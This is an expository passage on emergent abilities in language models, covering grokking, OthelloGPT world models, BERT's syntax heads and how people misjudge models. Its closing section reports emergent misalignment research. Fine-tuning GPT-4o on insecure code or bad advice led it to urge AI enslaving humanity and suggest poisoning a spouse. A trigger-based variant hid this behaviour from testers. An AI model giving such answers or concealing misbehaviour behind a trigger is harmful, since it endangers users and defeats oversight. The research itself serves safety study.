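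Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in each of two languages), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

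Du and colleagues re-scored the two exams by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. For one question, the Brier score is the sum over all options of

(probability given to the option − truth)²,

where "truth" is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The probability of the correct option stayed at the level of guessing until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving all four options a probability of 0.25.

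The Brier score can improve in this way without the model learning any answers. A model might pick one of four options at random, give it a probability of 0.7 and give the others 0.1 each. It would be right a quarter of the time, and its average Brier score would be 1.02. If it instead gave every option 0.25, its score would improve to 0.75 because it was no longer overconfident, though it would be no better at identifying the right answer. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores might have a similar cause, so a continuous measure can also mislead.

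The threshold doesn't seem to come from the exam format. RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice questions with worked examples in the prompt, but its scores improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four benchmarks that improved late are harder. They propose calling an ability emergent if it is absent from models with a higher pre-training loss and present in models with a lower one. When the amount of training text is fixed, loss falls as size increases, so a threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size.

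This definition handles well-trained small models better than the definition by size does. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. But loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so the figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained in the same way.

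Du and colleagues found that scores climbed "gradually" after the threshold. This only partly contradicts Schaeffer and colleagues, who were disputing claims of sharp and unpredictable changes. The result does contradict the idea that a continuous measure will always reveal steady progress. Anyone extrapolating the probability of the correct option from models with a loss above 2.2 would have predicted no improvement. A still finer measure might reveal earlier progress, but Du and colleagues had already tried the obvious ones.

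### When only the whole answer counts

Edit distance gives credit for almost correct answers, which isn't always appropriate. A bank has no use for a payment with three correct digits out of four, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For such tasks, the share of perfect answers measures what people need, and a jump in it is a real change in what they can do with the model. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences.

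Partial credit may also reward something other than the ability in question. The sum of 3,847 and 2,615 is 6,462. A model that answers 6,999 has the first digit right, which takes only a rough sense of size. To get all four digits right, it has to carry from one column to the next. Edit distance scores both on the same scale, so a smooth improvement could begin with better estimates and end with a method of addition. This may not have happened in GPT-3, but edit distance alone can't rule it out.

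*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) defines a jump as belonging to a combination of model, task, measure and prompt, so the same model may show a jump under one measure and none under another. This makes sense for jumps, but it would be odd to define the ability itself this way, since re-scoring a model's answers doesn't change what it can do. Havlík objects on these grounds to using the steepness of a curve to decide whether a property is emergent, arguing that a continuous measure would not alter the fact that the model has acquired it.

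### In-context learning as the explanation

Another sceptical argument is that most of the early tests included a few worked examples in the prompt, so a high score might show that the model can pick up a task from examples, not that it already had the ability being tested. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities result from "a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge".

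They argue that the abilities observed in earlier studies all depend on in-context learning. Models further trained on written instructions often don't need examples in the prompt, but probably because this training makes them use in-context learning implicitly. If so, a long list of separate abilities can be explained by a few ingredients. *From Approximation to Emergence* accepts such a breakdown for some abilities and recommends testing an ability without worked examples before claiming that it is emergent.

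Havlík replies that a network does nothing without an input. Inputs are part of how it works, so it makes no sense to credit an ability to the prompt instead of the model. He adds that at the level of single neurons there are only patterns of activity, with nothing to mark some as worked examples and others as the question. He therefore infers that the behaviour belongs to the model as a whole.

The part about neurons is unconvincing. Researchers can find out whether an example matters without recognising it inside the network, by removing it from the prompt and running the model again. If the score collapses, the example was necessary. But Havlík is right that the prompt can't be the whole cause. If the same worked examples help a large model but not a small one, the difference must be in the models.

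Lu and colleagues' result therefore reduces the number of new abilities but does not show that there are none. If a model solves 20 kinds of puzzle because it can learn from examples, counting 20 separate emergent abilities would be misleading. That one ability, in-context learning, would still need an explanation and could be new in larger models.

### Sharp changes under continuous measures

Since then, researchers have looked for sudden changes that don't depend on a cutoff. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked continuous measures, including the length of the words the models produced, the vocabulary they used, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Several of these measures changed abruptly at the same point, and the paper presents this as evidence that the models had reorganised.

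A single badly chosen measure can't easily explain a coincidence like this, but the measures may not be independent. If a model starts to produce real words instead of fragments, its vocabulary and average word length could both change in one step. That would be a real change, though perhaps a single, fairly simple one. The models were also small, so the result shows that such changes can happen in a transformer but doesn't show that they caused the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM.

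*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the reported jumps. It cites studies that found sharp changes under continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and in internal representations during a single training run. According to the survey, researchers do not yet know which of the changes in behaviour reflect a new internal mechanism.

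### A fault in the instrument

The work of Schaeffer and colleagues supports part of the gap view, because the apparent suddenness of GPT-3's arithmetic came largely from how people measured it. But the mistake had little to do with human cognitive capacity. If a thermometer had only a single light that came on at 100 °C, a person watching it would record a sudden change as a pan of water warmed up, and so would a computer connected to the light. A better thermometer would correct both records without making the person or the computer more intelligent.

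The remedy for GPT-3 was similar. Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same answers differently and asked the model more questions, which took some insight but no knowledge of what its billions of parameters were doing. A forecasting program given only the original scores would have made the same mistake as the people who drew the charts, because both lacked the necessary information. People could already understand the problem at the time, since Wei and colleagues had described it in the paper that made the jumps famous.

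The light also can't show whether the water is boiling. It would come on in the same way for a pan of oil, which doesn't boil at 100 °C. And if a better thermometer replaced the light, the boiling would still be real. Similarly, the shape of a score curve doesn't settle whether a model has a new property.

A smooth curve is especially uninformative when it shows an average. If a test covers ten skills, and models acquire each one all at once but at different sizes, the average score rises by a tenth with each skill. With thousands of skills, the steps would be so small that the curve would look smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis of this kind by Michaud and colleagues, in which language consists of many discrete subtasks and larger networks learn more of them. They call it very interesting, and consider it possible that some abilities do appear abruptly while others only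 seem to.

OpenAI's earlier paper *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) tested whether models of different sizes knew who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The loss on the correct answers fell smoothly as the models grew, but the answers themselves changed a great deal. The smallest models gave no significant probability to any sensible answer. Larger ones named a president, but mostly chose George Washington for both questions. Only the largest distinguished between "first" and "second" and got both right. The smooth curve does not show at what size that distinction appeared, or whether the largest models had formed some new internal structure to make it.

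## New mechanisms found inside models

To find out whether a model has formed a new internal structure, researchers have to look inside it while it works. Berti and colleagues, building on the definition of emergence by Krakauer and colleagues, suggest asking three questions about an ability:

1. Does a low-dimensional circuit track it? A circuit is a group of connected parts of the network that does a particular job. It is low-dimensional if a few numbers are enough to describe its state.
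2. Does intervening on the circuit change the behaviour?
3. Does the circuit screen off the weights, so that they add nothing once we know its state?

An internal structure is a mechanism if altering it changes the behaviour in the predicted way, which is the second question. The third is whether it is also a good summary. Berti and colleagues say that without evidence from inside the network, "emergence" reduces to "observer-side surprise". Nobody has yet tested most of the 137 abilities listed by Wei and colleagues against this standard.

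Besides the three questions, the novelty view needs a comparison, because a circuit that passes all three tests in a large model could also exist in a small one. Researchers who save copies of a network during training can make this comparison easily by checking whether an earlier copy had the circuit.

### Grokking

The best-understood case is grokking, the late generalisation in Havlík's example. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation such as addition or division. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

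The arithmetic was modular, so counting returns to zero after a fixed number, as on a clock. In one run, a network was trained on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. It was almost perfectly accurate on these within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become as accurate.

The delay before the networks generalised depended on the amount of training data. For one operation, when the training set held 25–30% of the equations, removing 1% raised the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out equations tended to rise together. On a few complicated operations, the networks did not generalise in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the equations.

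Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of networks that had learned modular addition. In some plots, the numbers lay in a circle.

### How the network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what the circle was for. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network quickly memorised its training pairs. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through those pairs), its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

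The network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. We can follow the method on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 7 = 3:

1. **Turn each number into an angle.** One hour is 360°/12 = 30°, so 8 becomes A = 240° and 7 becomes B = 210°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. They are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7.
2. **Combine the angles using trigonometric identities.**
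   cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0
   sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1
   The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is the angle for 3.
3. **Score every possible answer.** An answer with angle C gets the score cos(A + B − C). The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87.
4. **Repeat with other angles and add the scores.** If one hour is 150° instead of 30°, then 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. The totals are 2 for the answer 3 and 0 for its neighbours. The best wrong answers, 1 and 5, now have a total of 1.

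The last step increases the lead of the correct answer from 0.13 to 1. This matters more for the real network than for the clock, because with 113 numbers and a single set of angles, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network uses five sets, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies. Adding one to a number moves its point 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps around a circle of 113 steps, depending on the frequency.

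Nanda and colleagues found the network's trigonometric method, which nobody had programmed into it, by examining the weights. To test this finding, they removed the key frequencies from the network's output, and performance fell to chance. Removing everything else instead improved performance, cutting the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one part of the network with simple formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

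The first two of the three questions therefore have clear answers. For the third, Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency. The sum accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores, and using it reduced the loss on the test pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The five cosines are therefore enough to predict whether the network will add correctly, but calculating its exact scores still requires the details behind the remaining 5%.

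### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they used two measures to look for them in earlier copies of the network. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, and it falls as the circuit improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs without the key frequencies, and it rises as the network starts to rely on the circuit for answers it had memorised.

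| Epochs | Inside the network | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary loss on test pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1,400 | The network memorises the training pairs | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | The circuit forms | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The jump therefore came after the network had built the circuit. Nanda and colleagues attribute the last phase to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's weights during training. The circuit solved the task with smaller weights than memorisation did, so training gradually removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok.

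Someone who watched the restricted loss fall would be much less surprised by the jump in test scores than someone who watched only the scores. But the network had the circuit at epoch 14,000 and not at epoch 1,400, regardless of what any observer knew. Its parameter count and training data were the same at both times, so neither explains the difference. This is good evidence for the novelty view, where "new" means new compared with an earlier state of the same network.

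Havlík predicted that even a detailed account of a network's parts would not let anyone deduce its ability to generalise. For this network, someone who understands the circuit can make that deduction, because angles add in the same way for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data. The ability is still real after it has been explained, as rigidity was for Anderson.

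This work also gives the gap view some support. Nanda and colleagues defined both measures using frequencies they had found in the trained network, so nobody could have used the measures to forecast the jump the first time. They say they lack a general theory of when such a change will happen, and they warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work on a very small network.

Grokking itself is weaker evidence of a new mechanism than the circuit is, because the delay can occur without a clever circuit. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found the same delay in much simpler methods, including linear regression, which fits straight lines to data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay on tasks with images, language and molecules. They also eliminated it on the kind of arithmetic where people had first seen it, which shows that a network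 can learn arithmetic without a delay.

Different training settings also produce different circuits for the same sums, according to earlier studies described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Still, trigonometric addition does not seem to depend on one network design, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a network that generates images of the answers.

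### A game board inside a network

Modular addition has a short formula that researchers could recognise. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied a harder task, the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A person would normally keep track of the board to know which moves are legal.

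Li and colleagues trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only lists of moves, each a token naming a square, and never the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, they trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Tested on games with all four openings, this copy had an error rate of 0.02%.

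They then looked for the board with a probe, a small separate program used to detect information in a network's activations. The probe classified each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only calculate weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A more flexible probe reduced the error to 1.7%.

Li and colleagues then changed the board inside the network by adjusting the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, and let the network finish its calculation. Because the network tended to undo a change in the following layer, they repeated it over five layers. Across 1,000 test cases, the network's new predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, while its original predictions would have contained 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, the altered position could never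 occur in a legal game, but the new predictions contained even fewer errors, with an average of 0.06.

### Do researchers impose the description?

A sceptic can reply that researchers see a board because they went looking for one. A network has so many activations that a flexible enough probe might find almost any pattern in them. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises this possibility for OthelloGPT. The activations contain information about past moves, and the moves determine the board, so the probe itself may have computed the board. If so, the new structure would be in the observer's probe, as the gap view would predict.

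To test whether the probe was calculating the board itself, Li and colleagues trained the same flexible probe on a copy of the network with random weights, and it was wrong about 26% of the time. So the probe couldn't calculate the board from just any scrambled record of the moves. This is not quite conclusive, because training might have arranged the moves in a way that made the board easier to calculate. The altered boards are better evidence. If the board had existed only in the probe, changing the network's activations until the probe's output matched an altered board should not have led the network to the right moves for positions that could never have occurred in its training.

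*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later resolved much of the remaining doubt by showing that a linear probe can read the board after all if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". "Mine" means the colour of whoever is to move, so it switches between black and white every turn. The probe only computes a weighted sum, which is far too simple to work out which discs a move turns over, so the network must already have computed most of that.

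People watching a game naturally describe the discs as black and white, and the researchers tried those labels first. The linear probe didn't work with them, so the researchers couldn't impose just any description on the network. They lacked the right concept, which fits the gap view, but which concept was right depended on the network.

Better labels still leave a problem raised in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025): several descriptions may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses.

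### A model of the game or a bag of heuristics?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats OthelloGPT as strong evidence that a network can keep an internal model of a changing situation. Others doubt that this internal model is as tidy as a board with a set of rules. Krakauer and colleagues cite a study that described it as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

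One of these rules appears to be that if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. The rule applies only to that part of the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. OthelloGPT seems to have learned many local rules for trapping discs, whereas a programmer would write one and use it everywhere.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe can read the board even from an OthelloGPT with only one layer. Such a network has little room to work through a game move by move, so representing the board accurately may require less than it seems. The representation is new compared with the untrained network, but a much smaller network can have one too, so size comparisons don't support the novelty view here.

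Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn a new task. They gave each possible board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a few labelled games. Then they checked how the networks labelled other games. If a network represents games by their boards, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, but should not do so systematically when the boards differ.

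On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The network had learned to play legal moves, but it had not learned to use the board in new tasks.

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained some networks to output the whole board. Many of the boards were wrong, but they often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that the networks had recovered "enough of" the board to choose a legal move. That would be sufficient for their training task, because a network that has the full list of moves at each turn doesn't need to keep a perfect board from one turn to the next.

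The evidence is still mixed. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and compared how they represented the game. It claims more direct evidence that such models learn the board's layout. Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the board causes OthelloGPT's predictions. That seems harsh given how well the altered boards predicted the network's moves, although changing activations across five layers may have affected more than the board.

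By Berti and colleagues' standard, OthelloGPT does well on the first two questions and poorly on the third. Researchers can read a board from the network and change the network's moves by editing that board. But the network occasionally makes mistakes, which a program that applied the rules of Othello to a correct board would not. If the network relies on many local rules, knowing the state of the board isn't enough to predict those mistakes.

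An experiment on planetary orbits shows that a model can predict well without learning the simple law behind its data. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and looked for a formula that matched its answers. In Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them, but the formulas they found were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. A network given the true masses, positions and speeds recovered Newton's law every time. An observer who saw only the orbit predictions could easily have concluded that the transformer had learned this law.

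### Grammar during training

OthelloGPT and the adding network are toy models that don't process ordinary language. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues looked for a new structure in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles.

Researchers have studied BERT's attention heads, which are the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word draws on every other word. Some heads in a trained BERT specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head may link the adjective "ugly" to the noun "nests", and another may link the verb "builds" to its object, "nests".

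Chen and colleagues trained BERT three times from different random starting weights and followed these heads throughout. Each time, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, in two stages:

- At the start of the drop, the specialised heads appeared within a short period.
- Soon afterwards, the model got much better at a grammar test in which it had to prefer a correct sentence to a similar incorrect one.

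These changes remained abrupt when Chen and colleagues used continuous measures, so a cutoff in the scoring can't explain them. The internal structure appeared before the ability, as it did with modular addition.

But one thing can come before another without causing it. To test for a cause, Chen and colleagues changed what the model was trained to minimise:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ · (attention to grammatically related words).

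A positive λ discourages the specialised heads and a negative one encourages them. When Chen and colleagues discouraged the heads throughout training, the model never showed its sudden improvement in grammar. Their method prevented the structure from forming, whereas removing part of a finished network can do damage simply because other parts have come to rely on it.

The result is strong but not conclusive, because a model that can't pay much attention to related words might struggle with grammar however it would otherwise have learned it. Chen and colleagues report that across training runs with different starting weights, models with more of this structure were not reliably better at language tasks. Encouraging the heads from the start helped early on but made the final model worse, while suppressing them for just the first 3,000 steps improved the model, at least for a while. The heads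 seem to compete with some other useful strategy. They may be necessary for good grammar, but they are far from the whole explanation.

Nobody has shown that these heads are enough to predict the model's behaviour without details of the rest of the network, as the key frequencies nearly are for addition. Krakauer and colleagues still regard this kind of finding as a candidate for real emergence, because the loss falls as a new internal structure appears that seems to allow a simpler description. They compare it to flocking.

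### Mechanisms in larger language models

Some of this evidence now extends to more realistic tasks and larger models. A survey by Berti and colleagues describes a 2025 study in which Abramov and colleagues added more facts to the training data and thereby produced grokking on real-world questions that require a model to combine several facts. The survey also cites a circuit for abstract reasoning that Yang and colleagues reported the same year. The circuit first turns words into abstract symbols, then finds the pattern among the symbols, and finally retrieves the word that completes the pattern.

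Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the most familiar example from a commercial model. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats it as some evidence for a limited form of planning. On the first question, a few candidate rhymes track the ability well.

The third question is much harder for a model of this size. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic study that found the rhyme planning, stresses how complicated the model is even when it does simple things. Krakauer and colleagues quote the study's admission that the model's mechanisms "can apparently only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph", meaning a diagram of which internal features influence which others. They compare this to a Rube Goldberg machine, a contraption that does a simple job in an absurdly complicated way.

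Such complexity helps to explain why these models baffle people, but it counts against emergence by the standard of Berti and colleagues. If no description much smaller than the full network predicts a behaviour, then predicting it requires the details of the weights, and the behaviour isn't emergent, however impressive or baffling it is. It would be more like the centre column of Rule 30 than like a glider.

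But a large diagram may also mean that researchers are using the wrong concepts. Linear probes of OthelloGPT failed while the labels were "black" and "white", and Li and colleagues wrote that the network's representation of the board seemed to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

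## How human expectations of models fail

People who use chatbots may also start from the wrong concepts. They see a few answers, form an idea of what the model can do, and then decide what else to ask it.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing a language model answer one question changes people's expectations of how it will answer another. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, and the researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

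For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the changes followed regular patterns. BERT, the small language model from the grammar experiments, learned to predict from the text of two questions whether the first would change people's minds about the second. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

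Models don't follow the patterns people expect. Meta's Llama-2 worked out football players' positions after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. It also answered a question about consumer spending correctly but got a basic sum wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

A better model can do worse in practice if users misjudge its abilities. Suppose that one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who correctly judges the first model's abilities asks it only for arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user may conclude that the second model is good at mathematics in general. If the user asks it equally often about all three subjects, it gets a third of the questions wrong.

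Vafa and colleagues scored eight real models on how well people's expectations fitted them. Let b be a person's confidence that the model will answer a question correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that question is

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b),

which they then rescaled so that the average lies between 0 and 1. The number α sets how much more the model's wrong answers count than its right ones. For somebody who uses a model only when at least 50% confident in it, α is 1. For somebody who requires 99%, it is 99.

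| Confidence required before using the model | Score for GPT-4 | Score for Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But GPT-4 was only a point or two worse at 99%. Nearly all the weight at that threshold falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is close to 1 minus people's average confidence on those questions, which is a little over 60% for both models. It seems more important that people would have trusted either model's wrong answers so much. These confidence levels are BERT's estimates for 500 sampled pairs of questions, and people may have become better at judging chatbots since 2024.

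### Human tests for machines

A person who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) points out that language models have a different profile of abilities from humans. The same inference may therefore be wrong for a model.

This affects formal tests as well as casual impressions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) discusses tests of "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In one, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model passes if it recognises that this person will expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 failed. A person who passed the first version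 would presumably pass the second.

Ullman concluded that the model probably had no theory of mind. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors occurred instead because the models didn't work out that people can see into a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers spelled this out. So the original test may have overestimated the model's ability, and the altered one may have underestimated it. Keller and Eisenmann add that abilities come in degrees, even among people, so failing one task doesn't show that a model lacks the ability altogether.

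*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes a similar pair of errors. Some people take fluent conversation as a sign that a model has beliefs and feelings, while others take next-word prediction as proof that it understands nothing. Lin thinks both groups confuse competence at tasks with being an agent, and recommends asking which tasks a system can do reliably. Keller and Eisenmann give much the same advice on testing, but they think it is too early to rule out that models genuinely understand, whereas Lin says outright that current models have no human-like understanding.

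Lin also describes a 2024 trial in which doctors failed to benefit from an ability that GPT-4 had. Doctors with access to the model scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial on the same cases, the doctors and the model made separate assessments, which the model then combined. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The first trial doesn't show whether the doctors distrusted GPT-4 or didn't know how to use it.

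### Forecasts that miss in both directions

Specialists misjudge models too, and have often underestimated them. Keller and Eisenmann note that BERT and its successors came close to full marks on two early language benchmarks much sooner than expected. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute collected expert forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems.

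The experts' forecasts were too low, at least for that set. But we can't calculate their surprise in bits from the median forecast alone. An expert whose best guess was 14% might have given 33% a reasonable chance, or might have thought it almost impossible.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, expectations moved the other way. Its users predict when somebody will announce a "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass several different tests. Between August 2025 and July 2026, their median date moved later, to August 2028. Judging by the later forecast, they had expected such a system too soon.

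This is weaker evidence of an error than the programming score, because nobody yet knows the right answer. The people making forecasts may also have changed over the year. And since one system has to pass every test, a single persistent weakness can delay the milestone while models improve rapidly at everything else. A person who expects a model's abilities to rise together, as a student's often do, could easily underestimate a benchmark score and also expect a broad milestone too soon.

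### A model trained on insecure code

These forecasters at least knew which question to ask, whereas researchers found emergent misalignment before they had thought to look for it. In emergent misalignment, harmful training on a narrow subject affects a model's answers on unrelated ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the discovery.

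A team at Truthful AI, a nonprofit organisation, was studying how well models can describe their own behaviour. The researchers further trained GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that would leave the program open to hackers. The data included no statement that the code was insecure. They then asked the model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, and it answered 15. It rated its own alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values, at 40.

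They were suspicious of that low number, so they asked the model for a napalm recipe. It refused, but when they asked harmless questions, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity and suggested that a woman tired of her husband should bake him muffins containing antifreeze.

Betley and colleagues reported the finding in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They and others tested a range of models to find out what caused it:

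| Model | Further training | Harmful answers to harmless questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | None | Almost never |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| GPT-4o | Secure code | No broad misalignment |
| GPT-4o | Answering dangerous requests instead of refusing | Much less often than after insecure code |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Insecure code | Less often than GPT-4o |
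| GPT-4o mini | Insecure code | None, unless the researchers asked for code |

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The lower figure comes from 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, so it is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved. It is still far above the rate for the original GPT-4o.

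The comparison with secure code shows that extra training on programming is not enough to cause this effect. Betley and colleagues also changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its other answers remained normal. So the same code can have different effects depending on what the surrounding text implies about whoever is supplying it. The Decoder describes another experiment in which models learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. They gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was there, so a tester who didn't know about it would have found nothing wrong.

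A survey also provides direct evidence that other specialists did not expect this. Before publication, the team asked AI safety researchers how surprising they would find each of a list of possible experimental results. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the survey showed the real result was highly unexpected. Asking beforehand matters because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. However, respondents rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so it can't be converted into bits either.

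### The "toxic persona"

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that emergent misalignment is surprising because of how people describe it. People describe the training as "producing insecure code" and the result as "being generally evil". The first description gives no hint of the second, but the two behaviours may be closely connected in the model.

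Wang and colleagues at OpenAI first checked that the effect didn't depend on code. They wrote 6,000 requests for advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on the incorrect answers, but not when trained on the correct ones. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

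Broad misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, which gives it only a score for each answer it produces. The earlier models had learned from answers written by another model, and those answers might have contained subtle signs of a malicious author for the new model to copy. A score carries far less information, so the researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

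To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's activations into a very large number of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Run GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after the harmful training, and record how active each of 2.1 million features is.
2. Select the 1,000 features whose activity increased most.
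3. Strengthen or weaken each one artificially while the model is running, and see whether its answers become more or less misaligned.
4. Look up the ordinary texts that activate the features with the largest effects.

Ten features stood out. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text mainly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the models with harmful training. Several others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

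They propose that GPT-4o learned features for the many kinds of character in its pre-training text. Training on bad advice favours any change that makes bad advice more likely, and strengthening the feature for dubious characters is one such change. This feature also affects answers on other subjects, so those get worse too.

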